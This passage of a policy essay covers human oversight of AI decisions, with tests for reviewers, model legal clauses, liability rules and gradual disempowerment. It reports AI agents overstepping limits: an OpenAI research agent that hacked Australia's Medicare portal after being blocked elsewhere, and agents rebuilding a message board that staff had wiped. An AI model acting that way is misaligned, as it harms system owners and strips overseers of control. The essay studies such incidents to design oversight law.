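Her employer may still think she is bad at her job, because she makes 219 mistakes in 10,000 decisions (199 wrongful refusals and 20 misses), while a colleague who approves everything without reading it makes only 50. Ranking staff by accuracy would put the colleague ahead, but it treats every mistake as equally serious, which is usually wrong. The careful reviewer holds up about 6.6 good requests for each bad one she stops, so her reviews prevent more harm than they cause if a bad act does more than 6.6 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. A needless day's wait for a refusal letter does much less harm than a wrongly refused loan.

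A second careful reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 40% of the 50 bad requests, both miss 16%, so only 8 go ahead. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss the same 20, and all of those go ahead. This is another reason a rule requiring two approvals, like Uber's, proves little by itself.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

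The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. The rules then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can make one seem safe enough to adopt by promising that an official will have the final say. This promise also moves responsibility for the results from the agency and the vendor to the official.

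Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that weak oversight still stops some harm. In the example above, the careful reviewer stopped 30 of the 50 bad acts. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Green can answer that the figure of 30 is an assumption, and that an agency with only a hurried reviewer will claim to have a careful one. An agency might also have rejected the system if it had known that 45 bad acts would get through.

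The Uber case is a better reply to Green's argument. The rule on human involvement gave the drivers grounds to challenge their dismissals rather than legitimising Uber's system, and three of them won because the court checked the company's claim of human involvement instead of accepting it. But Uber had closed their accounts between 2018 and 2020, and the ruling did not come until 2023. Green's argument is strong against rules that accept a reviewer's presence as enough, but much weaker against a rule that makes the deployer prove, before using the system and regularly afterwards, that its reviewers catch mistakes.

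The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a related worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched itself off, leaving the pilots suddenly in charge of an aircraft they did not understand. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how the automation had put them in that position.

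Cigna's denial letters follow this pattern. The patient with the $350 bill received a denial signed by a doctor who had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. He could see her name, but he couldn't see the program, or who had decided that doctors didn't have to open the files.

One objection to Elish is that reviewers are sometimes at fault. An officer who has ten minutes for each file and spends them on her phone should not be able to blame the software, and if reviewers could never be blamed, some would stop reading the files. The five conditions help to establish who is responsible. An officer can fairly be held responsible for approving a refusal if she had the information, competence, time and authority to stop it, and no reason to fear doing so, but if her employer withheld any of these, the employer should be held responsible. An inspector therefore has to find out which conditions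 held before asking who approved the refusal.

### Tests an inspector can run

**Time per case.** The inspector times a competent officer reading a typical file properly, then compares that time with the approval times in the log. If a proper reading takes four minutes and half of all approvals took less than ten seconds, the review is not real. She should also check the shortest times, because a few long cases can raise the average. Cigna's figure was an average, and signing in batches meant that many claims got no individual attention.

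This test can expose a bad process but cannot confirm a good one, because officers can pad their times.

**Refusal rates.** The careful reviewer in the example refuses 2.29% of requests, so she would approve 200 in a row on only about one morning in a hundred. If an officer does so every day, either she isn't reading the requests or the agent makes far fewer mistakes than the example assumes. The inspector can find out which by comparing officers who are assigned cases at random. If one officer stops 23 requests in a thousand and her colleague stops none, the agent's quality cannot explain the difference.

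She should also check what happened after each refusal. If managers reverse nearly all of them, the officers lack authority. If the officers who refuse most get worse ratings or lose their bonuses, they are being penalized for refusing. Dastra, which sells compliance software, advises companies to keep records of the decisions their reviewers overturn. The law should not set a minimum refusal rate, because officers would meet it by refusing good requests.

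Planting errors is the most informative test. The inspector inserts requests that a competent reviewer should stop, such as a fictional applicant whose credit file contains a debt at somebody else's address. As in Anthropic's study, the approval gate must stop these requests from taking effect even if the reviewer approves them.

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all ten planted errors about once in 10,000 tests, because 0.4^10 is roughly 0.0001. A hurried reviewer who catches 10% would miss all ten about 35% of the time. If an officer misses all ten, the inspector can be almost certain that the officer catches fewer than 60% of errors.

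The inspector also needs a pass mark.

| Errors caught out of ten | Careful reviewer (60%) | Hurried reviewer (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 35% |
| One to three | 5.5% | 64% |
| Four or more | 94.5% | 1.3% |

A pass mark of four separates the two well, but about one careful reviewer in 18 would still fail by chance. An officer who fails should therefore get a second test before anyone draws conclusions.

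These odds assume that the planted errors are equally hard and that catching one does not help with the next. A deployer that chose the errors itself could make them too easy, and ten copies of the same mistake would test only one skill. The supervisory authority should therefore choose the errors, partly from mistakes the agent has made. The deployer should spread them over several weeks and include some late in a shift, since Anthropic's testers did worst after many requests. Officers may know that some errors are planted, but not when they will appear.

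An inspector can test whether officers are making their own decisions by hiding the AI's recommendation from some of them. Suppose the agent recommends refusing 400 loans, and the inspector randomly divides the files into two groups of 200. Officers who see the recommendation grant 4 loans, and officers who see only the file grant 30. The recommendation probably determined the outcome of about 26 cases in the first group, although an officer approved each refusal.

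The test does not show who was right, so the inspector has to read the disputed files. The agent may have noticed a risk that the officers missed, or the officers may have favoured applicants like themselves, as the professionals in the Commission's experiment did. Reviewing without advice takes longer, so a deployer could do it for a small random sample and keep its usual procedure for the rest.

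If officers catch planted errors in a quiet test room but miss them at their desks, the likely problem is their workload. If they miss them in both places, they probably lack training or information. A deployer can fix either problem without replacing the officers.

### Model wording

The section below would follow the permission clause. Like the Amsterdam court, it requires the deployer to prove that its human approvals are real decisions. Paragraph 4 is included because of Elish's argument.

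An approval counts as a person's decision only if that person had the information, competence, time and authority to withhold it. The deployer must not penalise anyone for withholding approval in good faith. Before relying on a person's approvals, and every six months afterwards, the deployer must test that person by planting at least ten realistic errors across their ordinary work. The supervisory authority chooses the errors and sets the pass mark, and the deployer must ensure that no planted request takes effect. For a random sample of cases, the deployer must also have a person decide before seeing the AI system's recommendation. It must then compare the results with its ordinary approvals and examine the differences. If a person fails two tests in a row, the deployer must not rely on that person's approvals until it has corrected the cause, and it must first examine the workload, the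 information supplied and the training. It must not discipline anyone on the basis of a test alone. Every year, the deployer must send the supervisory authority the test results, the time spent per case, the refusal rates and the number of refusals that managers reversed.

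## Enforcing the duties and assigning liability

The refused applicant would notice if the lender sent her no letter, but not if the letter gave a false reason, the log had a gap, or an officer approved the refusal without reading her file. Companies are usually best placed to detect such breaches, but they have little reason to report themselves. For each duty, a drafter therefore has to ask who would notice a breach, who could prove it, and what the consequences would be.

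| Duty | Who would notice a breach | How to prove it | Fines under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The applicant, if no letter comes; probably nobody, if the letter is false | Submit altered files to the same model | Each member state decides |
| Logging | Nobody, until an authority or court asks for the log | Compare the log with other companies' records | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
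| Permission | Staff who approve requests | Approval times, refusal rates, planted errors | The same, but only for failures of oversight |

### Fines

Article 99 of the AI Act sets three maximum fines: 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, 15 million or 3% for breaches of other listed duties, and 7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit for a large company is whichever of the two amounts is higher, and for a small or medium-sized company it is whichever is lower.

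Breaches of the logging and oversight duties fall in the middle tier of fines, because that tier's list includes the provider's duties under Article 16 and the deployer's under Article 26. The list omits the right to an explanation under Article 86. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches outside the list, so a lender that ignores requests for explanations might get a large fine in one country and a warning in another. In some cases the GDPR also applies, with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover for violating the right to an explanation under its Article 15. But if an officer really considered the file, the applicant has to rely on Article 86 and whatever penalty her country has chosen.

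The size of a fine matters less than the chance of getting one. Suppose a lender has 100 employees and a turnover of 40 million euros. Its maximum fine is 1.2 million euros, and keeping and reading its logs properly would cost 40,000 euros a year. If the authority catches one offender in a hundred each year, the expected fine is 12,000 euros, so the lender saves money by breaking the law. Doubling the maximum would raise the expected fine only to 24,000 euros. If the authority caught one offender in twenty, the expected fine would be 60,000 euros, and complying would be cheaper.

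### Reports of serious incidents

An authority catches more breaches if companies have to report them. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the details later. Article 73 will probably have little effect on lenders before 2 December 2027, for the same reason as Article 86.

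In Osborne Clarke's text, a serious incident also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A refusal based on the applicant's sex would clearly count. The stranger's debt might count too, since the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. But nobody at the lender or the provider knew about the debt, and the 15 days don't start until one of them finds out.

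### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file.

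OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger.

| Interval | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
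| Email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the breach to 18 June, which makes the gap between the breach and the email one day longer. The portal stayed online until 15 September, so anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it for 88 days.

The logging duty would have shortened the delay more than the other two duties, but only if it had required someone to read the logs. OpenAI already had the records, and it found the breach by searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Under the logging clause proposed earlier, it would have had to flag entries that suggested a serious mistake. Entries showing that an agent was repeatedly blocked by a website and then obtained internal files from it would probably have been flagged. If someone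 had read that flag within a week, OpenAI would have known about the breach by 26 June.

Software would have to do most of the flagging. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told US senators that agents often take too many actions too quickly for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Searching old records is expensive. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

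A permission duty might have prevented the breach, but only if an approval gate had recognised the attack among thousands of harmless requests. The agent was allowed to visit the portal, and it attacked through the page that ordinary visitors use. If the gate had missed the attack, Services Australia would not have learned of the breach any sooner. A duty to explain wouldn't have helped during the first 54 days either, because OpenAI could not explain an action it had not noticed.

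None of the three duties clearly covers the next 29 days. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the Australian inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day limit like the one in Article 73 on 27 August, two weeks before the email.

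Article 73 would probably not have applied even if the portal had been European. It covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and OpenAI was using an internal model for research. The AI Act also excludes testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A drafter should base the duty to report on what the system did, regardless of its stage of development.

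The government was partly at fault for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency's staff rated the incident as low impact even after confirming the weakness. The law should name an office that receives reports at any hour and must pass them on. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

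Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Disclosure therefore depended on OpenAI volunteering information that could expose it to prosecution, and a harsher liability law would give companies more reason to stay silent. Article 99 partly addresses this problem by requiring authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company reported its own breach. A drafter could go further by guaranteeing a smaller fine for prompt reporting and adding a separate fine for hiding an incident.

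In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

### Evidence rules that do an inspector's work

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, gives companies a reason to keep logs even if regulators never inspect them. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, including software, that go on the market after that date. Once an injured person presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

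In the staged accident with a care robot, an elderly woman had bruises consistent with a collision. Normally she would have to find a fault in software she cannot inspect. Under the directive, a manufacturer that withholds the robot's log would have to prove that the robot was not defective. She would still have to show that the defect caused her bruises, but the court can presume this too if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury.

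The directive also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. One of its recitals gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. Where the law requires logging, the absence of a log therefore counts against a manufacturer that says it has nothing to disclose, even if no authority ever fines it.

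The refused applicant gets none of this help, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. She can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, but she would have to prove that a breach caused her loss, and the lender holds most of the evidence. In 2022 the Commission proposed disclosure rules and presumptions for other claims about AI, in a separate AI Liability Directive, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A new law on consequential actions should include such rules and presumptions. If a lender can't produce the log of a refusal, the court should accept the applicant's plausible account of what went wrong unless the lender disproves it.

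### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), it prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A Californian lender could not defend a claim solely by saying that its AI agent had refused the loan on its own. It could still argue that the credit agency had supplied the wrong debt figure, or that the refusal had caused the applicant no loss.

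Blaming the AI system was already a weak defence. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that an influential American statement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

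AB 316 does not specify how the developer and the user should share the blame. Yao would decide this mainly from the log, by finding where the agent went beyond the task it had permission to do. In one case he discusses, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log could show whether the agent had ever presented that commitment to him. If it had, and Heyneman had agreed, he would have a poor case against the developer. If it had not, a court could ask why the developer had built an agent that could commit its user to such a sum without checking.

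The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would go further than AB 316, but only for hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of that law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

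The words "had reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing its agents. The rule for operators is less clear, at least in MeriTalk's account, because software cannot be reckless in the legal sense. The bill should state that liability depends on the operator's own recklessness.

The bill would not help a borrower who is refused a loan, and its prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. Courts may clarify existing law first. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

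### Contracts that pass the bill on

While legislators try to make developers responsible, some developers are using contracts to move the cost to their customers. Meta's commercial terms, in effect since 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026), customers who use its business agents must also cover Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over that use. If such an agent misstates a shop's refund policy on WhatsApp, the shop may have to compensate its customer and pay for Meta's defence.

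These terms don't bind the customer, who never agreed to them, so she can still sue either company. But they weaken the incentive to prevent harm, because the shop pays for the mistakes of a model that Meta controls and the shop cannot inspect or repair. A company may fairly accept the risk of its own choices, such as giving an agent the wrong refund policy, but it should not have to cover losses that the provider caused by breaking the law, for example by withholding a log.

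The Product Liability Directive already bars manufacturers from using such contracts to exclude their liability to an injured person. In the United States, the proposed AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill's outline on Congress.wiki includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

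Contracts can also extend these duties to more companies. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic's usage policy, in effect since 12 November 2026, requires customers to keep human oversight of decisions with a high impact on people's rights and wellbeing. This requirement may apply to a lender long before the AI Act does. But the loan applicant is not a party to the contract and probably cannot enforce it, and Anthropic is unlikely to learn that a loan officer has stopped reading files.

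### Do the duties just reward paperwork?

Critics object that duties like these reward companies for producing documents. Cigna had doctors' signatures on its denials, and Uber could name the employees who had agreed to close an account. A company with a large compliance department can document a bad system more thoroughly than a careful small lender documents a better one.

Authorities can answer much of this objection by testing results. An examiner might pick 60 refusal letters at random and check the stated reasons against the system. If one letter in twenty gave false reasons, she would have about a 5% chance of finding none among the 60, because 0.95^60 is roughly 0.046. A lender whose 60 letters all pass has given fairly good evidence that fewer than one in twenty of its letters gives false reasons, even if it has little documentation.

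Tests of results work badly for rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that an agent hacks a website in fewer than one run in a million, an examiner would need about three million runs without a hack. The agent might also behave differently in a test. For these risks the authority must also examine precautions, including documents about them. It can still ask for proof that a precaution works, for instance by planting a fake attack in the logs and timing how long the company takes to notice.

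### Small deployers and certification

The cost objection is harder to answer. Suppose filing a ranking method, setting up logs and arranging tests costs a lender 20,000 euros a year, whatever its size. A lender that refuses 50,000 applications a year pays 40 cents per refusal, but one that refuses 500 pays 40 euros. Some small lenders would stop using their software, and some might leave the lending business.

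The EU has responded partly by easing the rules for smaller firms. The 2026 amendment extended several concessions, including simpler technical documentation, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover under 150 million euros. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of its AI, since firms of this size can build systems for surveillance or discrimination. The objection holds for duties owed to individuals, because an applicant who loses a flat is harmed as much by a small lender's decision as by a large one's.

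Duties scaled to risk would still help many small firms, because they mostly use AI for inconsequential tasks. A shop whose agent reorders paper would have almost no duties. A small lender would have the full duties for loan refusals, but not for an agent that answers questions about opening hours.

Certification can reduce the remaining cost. If an independent body tests the lending agent once for 60,000 euros and 300 lenders use it, the test costs 200 euros per lender. The AI Act mostly doesn't require independent testing. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance and attaches the CE mark, so the mark means only that the provider claims to comply.

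Independent certifiers may be lenient if they depend on providers for business, so the authority should assign them and recheck some of their work. Each certificate should cover a particular version of the system, with a new test when a change could affect decisions. Certification doesn't show whether a lender's own officers read the files, so the lender would still have to pay for tests with planted errors. A small lender could share that cost by running the tests through a trade association.

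### Model wording

The section below applies to all three duties. The 72-hour limit in paragraph 1 is shorter than the one in Article 73 because the first report may be incomplete. Paragraph 2 gives people who are refused a loan help similar to what the Product Liability Directive gives injured people.

> **1. Incidents.** A provider or deployer that has reason to believe that its AI system has seriously harmed someone, or has entered another party's computer system without permission, must tell the affected party and the supervisory authority within 72 hours. This duty also applies during research and testing. The first report may be incomplete. The authority must be able to receive reports at any hour. **2. Missing evidence.** If a provider or deployer does not produce a record or allow a test that this law requires, the court must presume that the affected person's plausible account is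 true. The company may rebut the presumption. **3. Autonomy.** A provider or deployer may not defend itself by arguing that the AI system acted on its own. **4. Contracts.** No contract may limit a company's liability to an affected person, or make another company pay for losses that the first company caused by breaching this law. **5. Penalties.** The same maximum fine applies to a breach of any of the three duties. The authority must reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports its own breach, and must impose a separate fine for concealing one. **6. Proportionality.** The duties depend on what the AI system can do to people, not on the size of the company. A deployer may rely on an independent certificate for the version it uses, but must still test its own staff and procedures.

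## How people can lose control although every duty is met

People can lose control of lending even if enforcement works and every lender gives true reasons, keeps a full log and has a careful officer approve each refusal. The argument that these duties keep people in control has five premises, and even if all five are true, the conclusion that follows is weaker than it seems.

### The five premises

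1. The duties cover every consequential action.
2. The person who approves an action receives a true account of it.
3. That person can judge it.
4. If she refuses, the action does not happen.
5. The record reveals departures from what people approved in time to correct them.

If all five hold, someone can learn of each action in time, judge it, and stop or change it.

| Premise | Can law require it? | Can anyone verify it? | If it fails |
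|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, for actions a drafter can describe | Partly; an inspector can't list agents nobody knows about | The action needs no approval and may leave no log entry |
| True account | Yes | Partly, by testing stated reasons on altered files | The approver agrees to something else |
| Judgement | Time, training and authority, but not understanding | Yes, by planting errors of known kinds | Approval is only a signature |
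| Effective refusal | Yes | Yes, by testing the approval gate; other routes are harder to check | She can object but not prevent |
| Timely record | Deadlines for reading it, but not insight | Mostly after the event | People learn of the harm too late |

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations discovered unapproved AI agents at work, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough. An agent can also keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has left and nobody remembers what it was for. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date.

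Even a true explanation may go unnoticed. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an unreliable new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then spent heavily on a modified version of the same system.

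A law can require a person to review an AI system's recommendations, but it cannot enable her to judge one that is too complex for anyone to understand. Testing her with deliberately planted errors shows only how often she catches known mistakes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) concludes that human review often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that British and European law focuses on arrangements that may not achieve their aims.

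**Effective refusal.** Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the power to stop an AI system only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Stopping a system may also work only temporarily. During the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, the company wiped a message board that its agents had built without permission, but the agents built a new one within days of evaluations restarting.

**Timely record.** OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until after an audit in July.

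Safeguards that each work most of the time can together still let through more than half of an agent's wrongful actions. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 such actions. The duties cover 900 of them, and approvers get a true account of 810. Approvers recognise 60% of those, or 486, as wrongful, the same rate as the careful reviewer in the earlier example. Their refusal holds in 437 cases. The other 563 actions go ahead, although every safeguard except the reviewer works nine times in ten. If people use the log to find 300 of those in time, the remaining 263 do lasting harm. The real result could be worse, because actions that the duties don't cover are also the most likely to be missing from the log.

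Better engineering and stricter inspections can raise all these figures. But even if every safeguard worked every time, people would control only each individual action, and might still not control the actions' combined effect.

### A benefits agency that approves everything properly

Suppose an agency pays income support to 100,000 households. Errors in their files cause it to overpay 4,000 households and underpay 4,000 each year. The agency buys an AI system that finds errors and recommends corrections. The system flags 4,000 cases a year, all as suspected overpayments. Caseworkers spend two hours on each case, with access to the whole file, and decide every case correctly.

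| Households | Number | Cases raised | Payments corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get too much | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Get too little | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Get the right amount | 92,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

All five premises hold for the cases that caseworkers see. Caseworkers refuse permission to act on the 1,000 false alarms, so nothing happens to those households. The other flagged households receive true explanations, and the log is complete. Yet the agency has stopped helping people who get too little, without anyone deciding that it should. The provider trained the system on past corrections, mostly recovered overpayments, so it learned to look for overpayments.

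The system also limits what caseworkers can do. Their screen lets them recover an overpayment over three months or twelve. The law allows the agency to write off the debt if repayment would cause hardship, but the screen doesn't show that option. A caseworker who sees that a family can barely buy food therefore chooses twelve months, the kinder of the two options shown.

After some years, the agency can't work without the system. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only 17% of those who once found errors without it are still there after eight years, and they are out of practice. Newer staff have only seen cases that the system raised. If the system breaks down, nobody knows which files to open. Crootof and colleagues cite an argument by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that agencies relying on automation lose the expertise and flexibility that justified their authority.

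One could fairly reply that the coverage premise is false here, because not raising an underpaid family's case is itself a consequential decision. But if the system needed approval for every case it did not raise, caseworkers would have to read the other 96,000 files, and the agency would have no reason to use the system.

### What a review of patterns could catch

Caseworkers can find underpaid households that the system missed by reading a random sample of the files it did not flag. One in 24 of those households gets too little, so a sample of 100 files has a 98.6% chance of including at least one that is underpaid. A sample of 500 would include about 21.

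A reviewer can find the missing option by comparing the screen with the statute. She can also count outcomes, and if the agency wrote off 6% of debts before it bought the system and none afterwards, she should ask why. To measure how much its staff depend on the system, the agency can switch it off for a week and test whether they can find known errors in files.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human review may not account for the whole difference. But an agency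 that checked only whether a person had approved each case would have missed the errors in the second group.

The clause below would add a review of patterns to the permission duty.

> **Pattern review.** Every year, a deployer whose AI system selects cases or options for people to decide must:
>
> (a) have people examine a random sample, drawn by the supervisory authority, of the cases the system did not raise;
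>
> (b) compare the options the system showed with all those the law allows, and report how often staff chose each one;
>
> (c) have staff select and decide cases without the system for at least one week; and
>
> (d) publish the results and correct any pattern that departs from the purpose of the law.

None of these duties could reveal a slow change in the standard that reviewers use to decide which families are in hardship. After ten years, reviewers will have learned what hardship looks like from cases that the system selected, so they may examine a sample and find nothing wrong. The agency could keep a set of old files decided by people who had never used the system, and compare new decisions with those. But standards also change for good reasons, and no test can reliably show whether reviewers changed their minds after reconsidering or absorbed the new standard from the software.

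A duty can also reveal dependence without ending it. If the week without the system goes badly, the agency still has to pay 100,000 households the following month, so it will switch the system back on. Retraining the staff may take years and needs a budget that the supervisory authority doesn't control.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define control in a way that does not depend on someone approving each act. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed their account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" and only press a button when a light goes on. They propose that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions.

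Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons and facts that matter in the situation. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, one piece of software seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

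The benefits system fails in much the same way. It flags errors that lose money, but it would not have flagged an error of the same size that left a family underpaid, even though the purpose of the law is to pay each family the right amount.

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. If a minister quietly wants to cut spending, the system tracks his reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A legislature that wants the system to track the statute's purposes rather than the minister's has to say so explicitly.

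Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both parts. In the benefits agency, the provider's engineers may know that the system learned from past recoveries and assume the agency has allowed for it. The agency's director may accept full responsibility but believe the system looks for every kind of error.

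Tracing also helps assign responsibility for the missing hardship option. The paper borrows a case in which a captain tells a man called Jim that all the prisoners will die unless he chooses one to be shot. Responsibility traces back to the captain because he created the choice. A caseworker who has to pick between two repayment plans faces a much milder version of Jim's choice, and most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed her screen. She should still check whether the system lets her do what she should, and its designers should make that check easy.

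These conditions show what the five premises miss, but they are harder to enforce. The paper leaves the required degree of responsiveness to be decided for each use, and an inspector cannot observe what a director understands. But the inspector can ask the director to explain in writing how the system selects cases, then compare the explanation with a sample of cases.

### What the person is there to do

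Crootof and colleagues argue that legislators often add a human to an automated process without deciding what that person is for, and they identify nine possible roles.

| Role | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | The caseworker refuses false alarms |
| Resilience: taking over or shutting down when the system fails | Nobody can take over any more |
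| Justifying the decision | She can explain the correction, but not why the system raised this family's case |
| Protecting dignity | A person considers the family's circumstances |
| Accountability | Her name is on the decision |
| Standing in as proof that someone has done something | Her presence reassures the minister |
| Friction: slowing the process | She takes two hours over each case |
| Keeping a job for a person | She has one |
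| Interface between the system and the public | She answers the family's questions |

The caseworker performs most of these roles well, so the agency can easily overlook the one that nobody performs. Each role also needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs to see how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who takes the blame only has to be present. An inspector can't test whether a duty of "human oversight" is met until she knows which of these roles the legislature wanted.

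Crootof and colleagues recommend stating the person's role in the law and regulating the whole system of software, staff and organisation. For a benefits agency, the law should expressly require resilience. The roles can conflict, though. If software makes fewer mistakes than a caseworker, a family may have to choose between a more accurate decision and one made by a person, and legislators should admit that they are making this trade-off.

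### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in a similar way, even if no AI system seizes power. People influence economies and governments deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because companies and governments need their work. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does most of that work, people will have less money to spend, strikes will lose their force, and a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages will have less reason to listen to citizens.

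The losses then reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing its staff can use the money to influence legislation and public opinion, which helps it replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might die out. They think nobody yet has a plausible plan to prevent this.

The benefits agency is a small example of the same change. A government that wanted to underpay poor families once needed caseworkers to cooperate, and some of them would have refused or told a journalist. With the system in place, the government may only need to change a setting.

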